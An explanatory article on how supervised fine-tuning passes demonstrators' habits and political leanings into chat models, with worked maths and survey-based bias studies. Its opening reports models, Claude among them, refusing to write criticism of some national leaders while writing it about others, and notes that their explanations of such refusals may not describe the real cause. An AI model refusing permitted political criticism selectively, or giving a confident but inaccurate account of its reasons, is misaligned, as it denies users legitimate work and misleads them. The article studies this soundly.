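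Chat models can show a clear political pattern whose cause is unknown. Meta's Oversight Board, a partly independent body, tested ten commercial models with seven kinds of request for political criticism. The Associated Press, in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, reports that Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one criticising the king of Thailand or China's leader. Across the ten models, criticism was much more likely when the target was in a country that permits it.

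The board couldn't determine why, but it suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) also warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal may sound confident and plausible without reliably describing what caused it.

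## How training turns writers' habits into model habits

The SFT loss counts every token of a demonstration, so the model learns the writer's style along with the facts. Most datasets have many writers with different habits, and the loss also determines how the model should combine those habits.

### Why the model learns a mixture

Suppose several demonstrators answer very similar prompts, so that $x$ can stand for any of these prompts. Writer $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the answers, and has a probability $p_i(y \mid x)$ of giving the answer $y$. The shares add up to 1. If someone picks an answer from the dataset at random, the probability of getting $y$ is

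$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(y \mid x)$$

The model's average loss on these answers is

$$-\sum_y \bar{p}(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(\bar{p}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy, $H(\bar{p})$, reflects how varied the writers' answers are, and training can't change it. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every answer the probability $\bar{p}(y \mid x)$. A model that reached this minimum would answer like a writer picked at random from the pool, with prolific writers picked more often.

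Here $y$ is the whole answer, including its length, layout, spelling and stance. The formula has no separate term for content, so the model should learn habits of style in the same way it learns facts.

Suppose 70% of the demonstrated answers to some kind of question open with a hedge. A model that also hedges 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.61 on that choice. Hedging half the time gives a loss of 0.69, and hedging 90% of the time gives 0.76. A model that always hedged would have an infinite loss, because 30% of the demonstrations open without a hedge.

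The model's output also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the model in the example hedges 70% of the time. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, which gives 0.49 against 0.09, so the model hedges about 84% of the time. If the software always takes the most likely option, the model always hedges. Someone using that model might conclude that every demonstration hedged, even though nearly a third didn't.

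That calculation treats hedging as a single option, but people hedge in many ways. Suppose the hedged answers use four openings equally often, each starting with a different token, while all the other answers start with "No". Each hedged opening then has a probability of 17.5%, and "No" has 30%. The model still hedges 70% of the time at temperature 1, but only about 58% of the time at 0.5. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model never hedges, even though most of the demonstrations did.

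Real models only approximate the mixture. Developers often make many passes through a small dataset, which may produce a model that people like better but that predicts new human answers less well. For example, as Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA on 1,000 examples, it became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen, while ChatGPT rated LIMA's answers more highly. The researchers therefore chose the final version by hand, from between the 5th and 10th passes through the data.

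### Why wordy writers count for more

Suppose one demonstrator, Anna, writes 10 answers of 300 tokens each, and another, Ben, writes 30 answers of 50 tokens each. Anna has written a quarter of the answers but 3,000 of the 4,500 tokens. If developers average the loss over all tokens, her answers contribute two-thirds of the terms.

Anna's extra weight matters for habits that recur throughout a text, such as spelling, sentence length and favourite connecting words. Where the model can't distinguish the two writers, its training data contains twice as many examples of her habits as of Ben's. This doesn't mean that the model will open two-thirds of its answers the way Anna would, because each answer has only one first token and she wrote 10 of the 40 openings.

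Developers could reduce Anna's influence by averaging the loss within each answer first, and then across answers. Every answer would then have the same weight, so Anna's share would fall to a quarter. But her influence on openings would almost disappear, because her first token would carry 1/300 of an answer's weight and Ben's would carry 1/50. She would account for about 5% of the weight at that position. The choice of averaging method can therefore change whose habits the model learns, even with the same writers and answers.

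### When the model can guess the author

So far, the writers' shares have been fixed, but in practice a prompt often gives clues about who would have answered it. If a developer sends all the gardening questions to Anna, a well-fitted model will answer gardening questions in her style and may answer other questions in Ben's.

The opening of an answer carries information too. Suppose that Anna and Ben now write equally many answers of the same length. Anna opens with a hedge 90% of the time and always writes "colour". Ben hedges 10% of the time and always writes "color". Before the answer begins, the two spellings are equally likely. Once the model has written a hedge, there is a 90% chance that the answer is one of Anna's, so "colour" should now have a probability of 90%. The general formula is

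$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_i P(i \mid x, y_{<t}) \; p_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $P(i \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that writer $i$ is the author, given the prompt and the answer so far. A model that fits the data well will act as if it were guessing the author, even though nobody has labelled the demonstrations with names.

A more ambitious hypothesis is that the model infers what kind of person wrote the demonstrations and takes on that person's other traits. The base model was trained on text by a huge number of people, so it may have learned that certain ways of writing tend to go with certain opinions. Training it on formal answers about gardening might then make it answer political questions like the sort of person who writes that way, even if no demonstration mentioned politics. If so, developers can't find out what their demonstrations teach just by reading them.

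A model that learns to hedge about gardening may go on to hedge about politics because it has learned a general habit of hedging. This is simpler than a process in which learning one trait changes an unrelated one, but the two are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary one trait in the demonstrations, such as formality, and look for changes in an unrelated trait that the demonstrations never showed.

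One of LIMA's answers fits the hypothesis. A user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip it to make it sleep. LIMA's answer included the claim "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." Zhou and colleagues had filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, so the claim is unlikely to have come from those. The question reads like a forum post, and the model may have imitated a forum member's answer. But LIMA's other sources could have included first-person text, and a single answer is weak evidence.

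### Can models tell writers apart?

The hypothesis requires that text reveals something about its author and that models can use it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. In MNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on each dataset twice, the second time with an identifier for each example's writer.

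| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Knowing who wrote a question shouldn't help anyone answer it, unless the writer has habits that give away the answer. The gain for CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant.

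Geva and colleagues then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone, choosing between the five most productive writers and "other". They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses a writer's examples or credits the writer with someone else's. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA writers and 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, who had produced 24% of that dataset. It scored below 0.5 for MNLI's top writers.

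The researchers also tested the models on questions by people whose work they had kept out of the training data, using five groups of minor contributors per dataset. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for every group than on a random sample of the same size. In the other two datasets, it dropped for about half the groups, by up to about 10 points in CommonsenseQA and 5 in MNLI. The CommonsenseQA results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence on their own.

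Some people write harder questions, which could also explain a drop in accuracy. Geva and colleagues checked this by taking the most productive writers one at a time and moving 10% to 30% of their withheld questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had just been hard, a few examples wouldn't have made them so much easier, so the models had probably learned the writers' habits. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the model was less sensitive to any one person because MNLI is larger and its work was spread more evenly among writers. If so, developers with large pools of writers would have less of this problem.

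In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied what happens when writers take shortcuts, such as spending little time or copying phrases from the passage they are writing about. They collected 1,225 reading questions from 73 crowdworkers and tracked seven signs of low effort. For each sign, they trained a model on questions by the third of workers who showed it most. In six of the seven cases, that model did worse on the remaining questions than models trained on questions by randomly chosen workers. For copying, its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 86.9% for the models trained on random workers' questions.

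Malaviya and colleagues also say they replicated Geva and colleagues' finding about new writers, but their figures don't show it. In six of seven comparisons, models tested on questions from new, randomly chosen writers scored within a point of models tested on a random mix of questions, and in the seventh they scored higher. How much a model depends on individual writers seems to vary a lot between datasets.

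### Individuals and demographic groups

Models that learn the habits of individual writers might also learn what people of the same age or education have in common. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this with people who rated texts. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identifying number, or both.

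Demographic details improved predictions for new texts when the raters had been seen in training, and the raters' identifying numbers improved them much more. Adding the details to the numbers didn't substantially change the results. Neither helped when the raters were new.

Orlikowski and colleagues found why the details had seemed to help. Most of the improvement came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so their details identified them individually. The details did not consistently help for raters with common profiles, such as white women in their fifties with a college degree. The model had learned how individuals rated texts, but very little about how their demographic groups did.

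This counts against a simple version of the inferred-author hypothesis, in which a model trained on the work of young graduates picks up the opinions of young graduates in general. But it doesn't refute it. Age, gender, race and education may be poor predictors of how someone rates a text, which would have left the model little to learn. A demonstration also contains far more clues about its author than four demographic labels do.

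Geva and colleagues studied models that chose between fixed answers, and Orlikowski and colleagues studied models that predicted ratings, so neither study covered chat models. The studies show that a model can learn one person's habits in training when those habits help with the task. In SFT, the task is to predict the person's words, so their habits always help.

### How 80 answers changed GPT-3

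A writer's habits matter more because SFT can change a model's behavior with very few examples. Two OpenAI researchers, Solaiman and Dennison, showed this in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They set out to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive topics. They chose eight categories, including health, relationships, terrorism and political opinion, and wrote down a position on each. For example, they wanted the model to be nonpartisan on politics unless an opinion undermined human rights or the law.

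They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten were on topics GPT-3 had handled badly, and the researchers gave the writer outlines for these. They also checked the answers to the broad questions and edited them to fit the positions. So the opinions in the data were mostly the researchers' own, although someone else wrote the prose.

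The style instructions called for "encyclopedic" answers that avoided contractions, colloquialisms, anecdotes and the first person, and ended with a summary sentence. The writer didn't follow them perfectly, since one published answer contains "don't".

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes and tested them on 40 new questions, five per category. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the researchers' position. These are some of the average ratings for the largest model:

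| Category | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The model kept nearly all its other abilities. On most of 18 standard tests, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning also affected the largest models most, so the trend at the time was for fewer examples to have more influence.

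The training set had no question similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the model must have learned something more general than the 80 answers in that set. Asked "When should I propose?", the original GPT-3 talked mainly about saving up for a ring. The fine-tuned version first said there was no "right time", then told the user to consider both partners' feelings. In the training data, the writer had answered questions about beauty and likeability in much the same way, by explaining that the answer depends on the person.

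Solaiman and Dennison speculated that the model was drawing on text from its original training that expressed the same attitude, which is close to the inferred-author hypothesis. However, the model could also have learned a rule such as "say that it depends" and applied it to marriage without inferring anything about an author. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

The PALMS study also can't show how much of the improvement came from the views expressed in the training answers. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. Its answers were less toxic than the original model's but more toxic than the PALMS version's. But the extracts weren't answers to questions, while the PALMS models were trained on answers that expressed the desired views. Either the question-and-answer format or the views could have raised their ratings. Solaiman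 and Dennison suggested that training a model on answers with the opposite values would be a better control.

The most relevant detail about the choice of writers is anecdotal. One of the researchers first wrote the answers herself, but the model's output was poor and tended to be more biased. She and her colleague concluded that a model's answers would be about as good as the ones it was trained on, and hired a professional. They didn't investigate the bias, so nobody knows whether it came from her opinions, her prose or something else. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says that methods like PALMS make it critical to consider the values and life experience of the engineers, writers and evaluators.

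### Why so few examples can be enough

The base model can already write in many styles, because it has seen them on the web. SFT only has to make one of them more likely than the rest. Suppose that a base model starts with odds of a million to one against the style of a helpful encyclopedia, and that each demonstration is ten times as probable in that style as in any other. After six demonstrations the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour. SFT doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the example shows how quickly consistent evidence adds up. Consistency matters because demonstrations that favour different styles would partly cancel out.

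Solaiman and Dennison saw something similar in preliminary tests. After about 60 examples, the largest GPT-3 model's punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question had mostly settled. But some of its old style survived the full training. One of its answers about sexual consent still contained a crude colloquialism unsuited to an encyclopedia.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned this idea into a general claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on text, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. They built LIMA to test whether a small set of examples would be enough for this later training, as the hypothesis implies. They made the prompts as varied as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant.

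Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading chat models of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. When the researchers trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT rated its helpfulness about the same. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

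The model also needed few examples to improve at conversation. LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, each with a single question and answer, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. When Zhou and colleagues trained a new version with 30 conversations added, it failed on only 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

LIMA's answers show at least one habit of the researchers who trained it. They wrote only 200 of the 1,000 answers in its training data, but in those they often acknowledged the question before answering it, because early tests suggested that this improved the model. When LIMA was asked how to help a bright six-year-old make friends, it began, "That's great that your daughter is so smart!"

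### Does SFT teach mostly style?

Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on people's preferences, but people can prefer a pleasantly written answer even when it is wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx demonstrated this problem in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) by fine-tuning one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On new school maths problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24%.

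They also sorted the models' mistakes by type and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. They concluded that the hypothesis was an oversimplification at best. All three did this work at Scale AI, which benefits if developers think they need a lot of training data, but the difference in accuracy is too large to dismiss for that reason. The formatting result matters more here, because when a developer buys 10,000 demonstrations to improve a model's reasoning, the first hundred may already have set its style.

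Later training may improve reasoning further without more demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a small amount of SFT on form alone taught a one-billion-parameter model the form. The model's reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training favours the successful ones.

Part of the disagreement came from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "superficial" with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They asked how short a computer program can be if it has access to a model and must reach a given score on a task:

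$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's parameters $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit on it.

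One program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the base version of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, from below 30% to 72.2% on school maths problems. But SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving on the same problems until its program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. This reconciles Zhou and colleagues' results with Raghavendra and colleagues', because a model can need very little information to score well but far more to reach its best score.

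*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) also found that SFT depends heavily on what the base model already knows. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models to find out what made SFT effective. How well a model could predict the training text was often a better guide to SFT's effectiveness than how closely that text resembled the test.

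All of these studies scored maths, translation or similar tasks, and none measured opinions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring style in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a chat model answer 1,000 questions and checked how the corresponding base model would have ranked each token of the answers at that position. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time.

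The tokens that differed most were words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", along with apologies, safety warnings and list numbers. Differences were greatest near the start of an answer. The chat model in this comparison, Llama 2 Chat, had both SFT and preference training, but Lin and colleagues found similarly few large differences in two models that had only SFT. They also got strong base models to answer about as well as some fine-tuned ones by using a carefully written prompt with only three examples.

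*Nudging* (2024) made a similar comparison and found that base and chat models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. This suggests that the people who write demonstrations have the most influence over choices that the web text left open, such as whether to begin with a greeting or a verdict.

Lin and colleagues took their results as strong support for the view that this training is mostly about style. But their method can make a change of opinion look like a small change of style. At each position, the base model was given everything the chat model had already written. If a chat model answers the parent who asked about a smartphone for her son with "No", the base model continues from there and will probably also argue against the phone. The method might then count one changed token out of 25 or so, even though that token determined which side the answer took.

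## Comparing a chat model's survey answers with those of population groups

Comparing tokens can't reliably show whether fine-tuning changed a model's opinions, so researchers usually give the model an opinion survey that people have already answered and see which groups' answers are closest to the model's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out a method that later studies have reused or adapted.

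### How OpinionQA works

The researcher Shibani Santurkar and her colleagues built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on guns, privacy, race, family life, trust in science and many other subjects. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each survey, and Pew recorded details such as their age, income, religion and politics, so Santurkar and colleagues could work out how each of 60 groups had answered. These groups included Democrats, widowed people, and people with a family income under $30,000.

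A group's opinion distribution on a question is the share of its members who chose each option. Santurkar and colleagues calculated a model's opinion distribution from its next-token probabilities, rather than by asking it the same question thousands of times. They gave the model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability that the next token would be "A", "B" and so on. They ignored all other tokens and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gave four letters probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and other tokens the remaining 0.40, its opinion distribution would be 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. They left the option to refuse out of this calculation and compared refusals separately.

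The study covered nine models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs. Four were base models, including davinci, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The other five had been trained further to follow instructions. They included text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were forerunners of ChatGPT.

### The representativeness score

Most survey options have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose a measure that depends on the order, the 1-Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest amount of movement that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. With the options numbered from 1 to $N$,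 it equals

$$W(D_1, D_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_1(k) - F_2(k) \right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, which occurs when all of one distribution is at the first option and all of the other is at the last. The representativeness score divides by this maximum, subtracts the result from 1 and takes the average over all the questions $Q$:

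$$R = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q))}{N_q - 1} \right)$$

A score of 1 means that the model's distribution matches the group's on every question. When the last option is a hedge, such as "neither", the researchers place it in the middle of the scale instead of at the end.

Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Four models with different opinion distributions would score as follows:

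| Model's distribution over the four options | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 1.0 | 0.67 |

A model that always gives the group's most common answer scores only 0.67, because that answer is at one end of the scale. The other 60% of the group are up to three options away, and the average distance across the whole group is 1. Always giving the second answer scores better, because nobody is more than two options away from it. A model that splits its answers evenly among the options scores higher still, even though it favors none of them, because its answers are spread out like the group's.

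The last row reverses the group's distribution and gets the same score as always giving the group's most common answer. A model can therefore lose points by favoring the wrong answers or by concentrating on too few, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

No model can score 1 for every group, since groups disagree with each other.

### How fine-tuning changed the scores

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models matched the public about as poorly as Democrats and Republicans matched each other on climate change.

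These are the scores of davinci and three fine-tuned models for some of the groups:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
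| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.698 |

The base model, davinci, was about equally close to very conservative and liberal people, while text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals by 0.060. On a four-option question, that gap is like moving 18% of the answers one option further away. Davinci was closer to people with low incomes and little schooling, whereas text-davinci-003 was closer to people with high incomes and postgraduate degrees.

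The fine-tuned model, text-davinci-003, is further than davinci from both liberals and very conservative people. Its score is 0.053 lower than davinci's for liberals and 0.111 lower for very conservative people, which is about twice the drop.

Santurkar and colleagues also name people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers as groups that all the models represented poorly. The detailed scores only partly support this. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 0.025 for davinci but almost zero for text-davinci-003, which matched every group badly. Widowed people scored 0.018 below people who had never married in davinci, but only 0.005 below them in text-davinci-003. The gap for religious attendance appeared only after fine-tuning. In davinci, people who attended services more than once a week scored 0.784 and people who never attended scored 0.782, but in text-davinci-003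 the scores were 0.689 and 0.700.

### Models trained without reinforcement learning

The scores of text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 are the most relevant to the effect of demonstrations. Santurkar and colleagues list both as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations, whereas text-davinci-003 also had reinforcement learning from human judgements. According to OpenAI's index of its models, the supervised data also included model-written answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. People's judgements therefore influenced the two earlier models too, because they helped decide which answers the models learned to imitate.

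The gap between liberals and very conservative people was 0.002 in davinci, 0.018 in text-davinci-001, 0.033 in text-davinci-002 and 0.060 in text-davinci-003. Only about a quarter of the increase from davinci to text-davinci-003 was present in text-davinci-001, after supervised training.

The share of the lean that came from supervised training depends heavily on the order of the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues repeated the whole test with each question's options in a random order. The gaps became −0.010, 0.044, 0.055 and 0.069, so about two-thirds of the shift was already present in the model with supervised training only. They are right that the general trend survives the shuffling.

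Treating these models as successive stages of one model is also a problem, because the base model changed between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a model trained partly on computer code, and then improved it to make text-davinci-003. Still, both sets of figures show some lean before reinforcement learning.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose survey answers were closest to those of OpenAI's fine-tuned models resembled InstructGPT's contractors, but they did not conclude that their method had identified the people who shaped the models.

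### Near-certain answers

For most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%. For instance, it approved of Joe Biden with more than 99% probability, but no large group of Americans, including Democrats, is that close to unanimous about him. This explains at least some of its low scores. In the worked example above, a model that always gives the same answer can't score more than 0.73.

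Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with a sharpened version of each group's answers, to separate how concentrated a model's answers were from which way they leaned. They sharpened the human distributions by applying a very low temperature, which puts nearly all the weight on each group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the top answers of the model and each group would therefore suggest that text-davinci-003 represented Democrats very well, but it gave the majority's answer nearly every time and left out the many Democrats who disagree with the majority.

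The three text-davinci models also rarely refused to answer. Their refusal rates were between 1.8% and 3.8%, compared with about 1.5% for survey respondents and 13.7% for the base model. InstructGPT, a close relative of these models, often hedged in ordinary prose, so a multiple-choice test may show a firmer stance than users would see in conversation.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

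Santurkar and colleagues next tested whether a prompt could correct the mismatch. They chose 500 questions on which groups often disagreed and 22 groups for the models to imitate. The prompt identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short autobiographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they counted only the method that worked best, so the results somewhat favor the models.

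When told to answer as a particular group, most models came closer to that group's answers. But they improved by similar amounts for most groups, so they still matched some groups worse than others. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.748 when told to answer as conservatives and 0.773 when told to answer as liberals, while the base model, davinci, scored 0.845 and 0.828. Davinci imitated all 22 groups better than text-davinci-003 did.

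A model's average lean can also hide large differences between topics. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and, for each topic, found the group whose answers were closest to a model's. Overall, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals, but on religion they were closest to conservatives. The researchers also calculated how often a model's closest group on a topic was its closest group overall, averaged over traits such as income and ideology. The figure was 57.5% for text-davinci-003, 56.2% for davinci and only 40.5% for text-davinci-001.

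### GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project. They tested one chat model from Anthropic.

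They again read the model's distribution from its token probabilities, but measured similarity differently. For a model's distribution $P$ and a country's distribution $Q$, the score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The distance is between 0 and 1 if the logarithms are in base 2. It compares the shares option by option and ignores the options' order. For the group that answered 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that always picked the first option would score 0.37, one that always picked the second would score 0.30 and an even split would score 0.80. Under the Wasserstein score, always picking the second option did better than always picking the first, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Scores from GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA therefore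 can't sensibly be compared.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its original training text was in English, and most of the people whose judgements were used in its preference training were North Americans. Durmus and colleagues suspected that both contributed to this similarity. But when they varied the amount of preference training, they found no strong effect on which countries the model resembled.

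Like text-davinci-003, the model was often far more certain than people are. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said that it was acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave these options 73.9% and 0.5%, and its written explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Without the instruction, the model had mostly answered that it depends on the situation, so naming a country replaced a noncommittal answer with a stereotype. Translating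 the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

### American politics in newer models

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat gave GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, almost the same test that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They asked it 1,506 questions from the same 15 Pew surveys and again read the answers from the probability of the first token.

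| Model | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.781 | 0.769 | 0.012 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.718 | 0.679 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.047 |

GPT-4.1 is much more capable than text-davinci-003, but their scores are nearly the same. GPT-4.1 is slightly further from both parties, and the gap between the two parties is slightly wider. This is the most direct comparison of an older and a newer chat model, though GPT-4.1 is no longer recent.

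*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a much broader test, also found a lean towards Democrats. It tested 43 models, and an August 2026 version includes GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The researchers told each model to pretend to be an American voter, asked whether it supported or opposed 46 policies, and compared its answers with those of 60,000 people in a 2022 election survey. They used principal component analysis to place everyone on the single scale that captures the most variation in answers. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.2.

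Every model fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o and three others were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the most conservative models, was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The positions did not depend much on the prompt's wording. When the researchers removed the instruction to pretend, the answers still agreed fairly well with the originals.

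The role assigned to the models mattered more. Aldahoul and colleagues also asked the models to vote on bills as members of Congress and to decide cases as Supreme Court judges. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most liberal models when it answered as a voter, but among the most conservative when it voted as a legislator. Most models looked moderate on the main party scale when they voted as members of Congress. A researcher's conclusion about a model's politics may therefore depend on which of these tests they chose.

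As in OpinionQA, the averages hide a lot of variation between issues. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared base and chat versions of three models, using the same voter scale:

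| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

The base versions were mostly near the political centre, and all three chat versions ended up near the average strong Democrat. The researchers conclude that later training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. This agrees with the difference between davinci and OpenAI's fine-tuned models in 2023, and it is better evidence, because each chat model was compared with the base model it was trained from. But the chat versions had both supervised and preference training, so the comparison can't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

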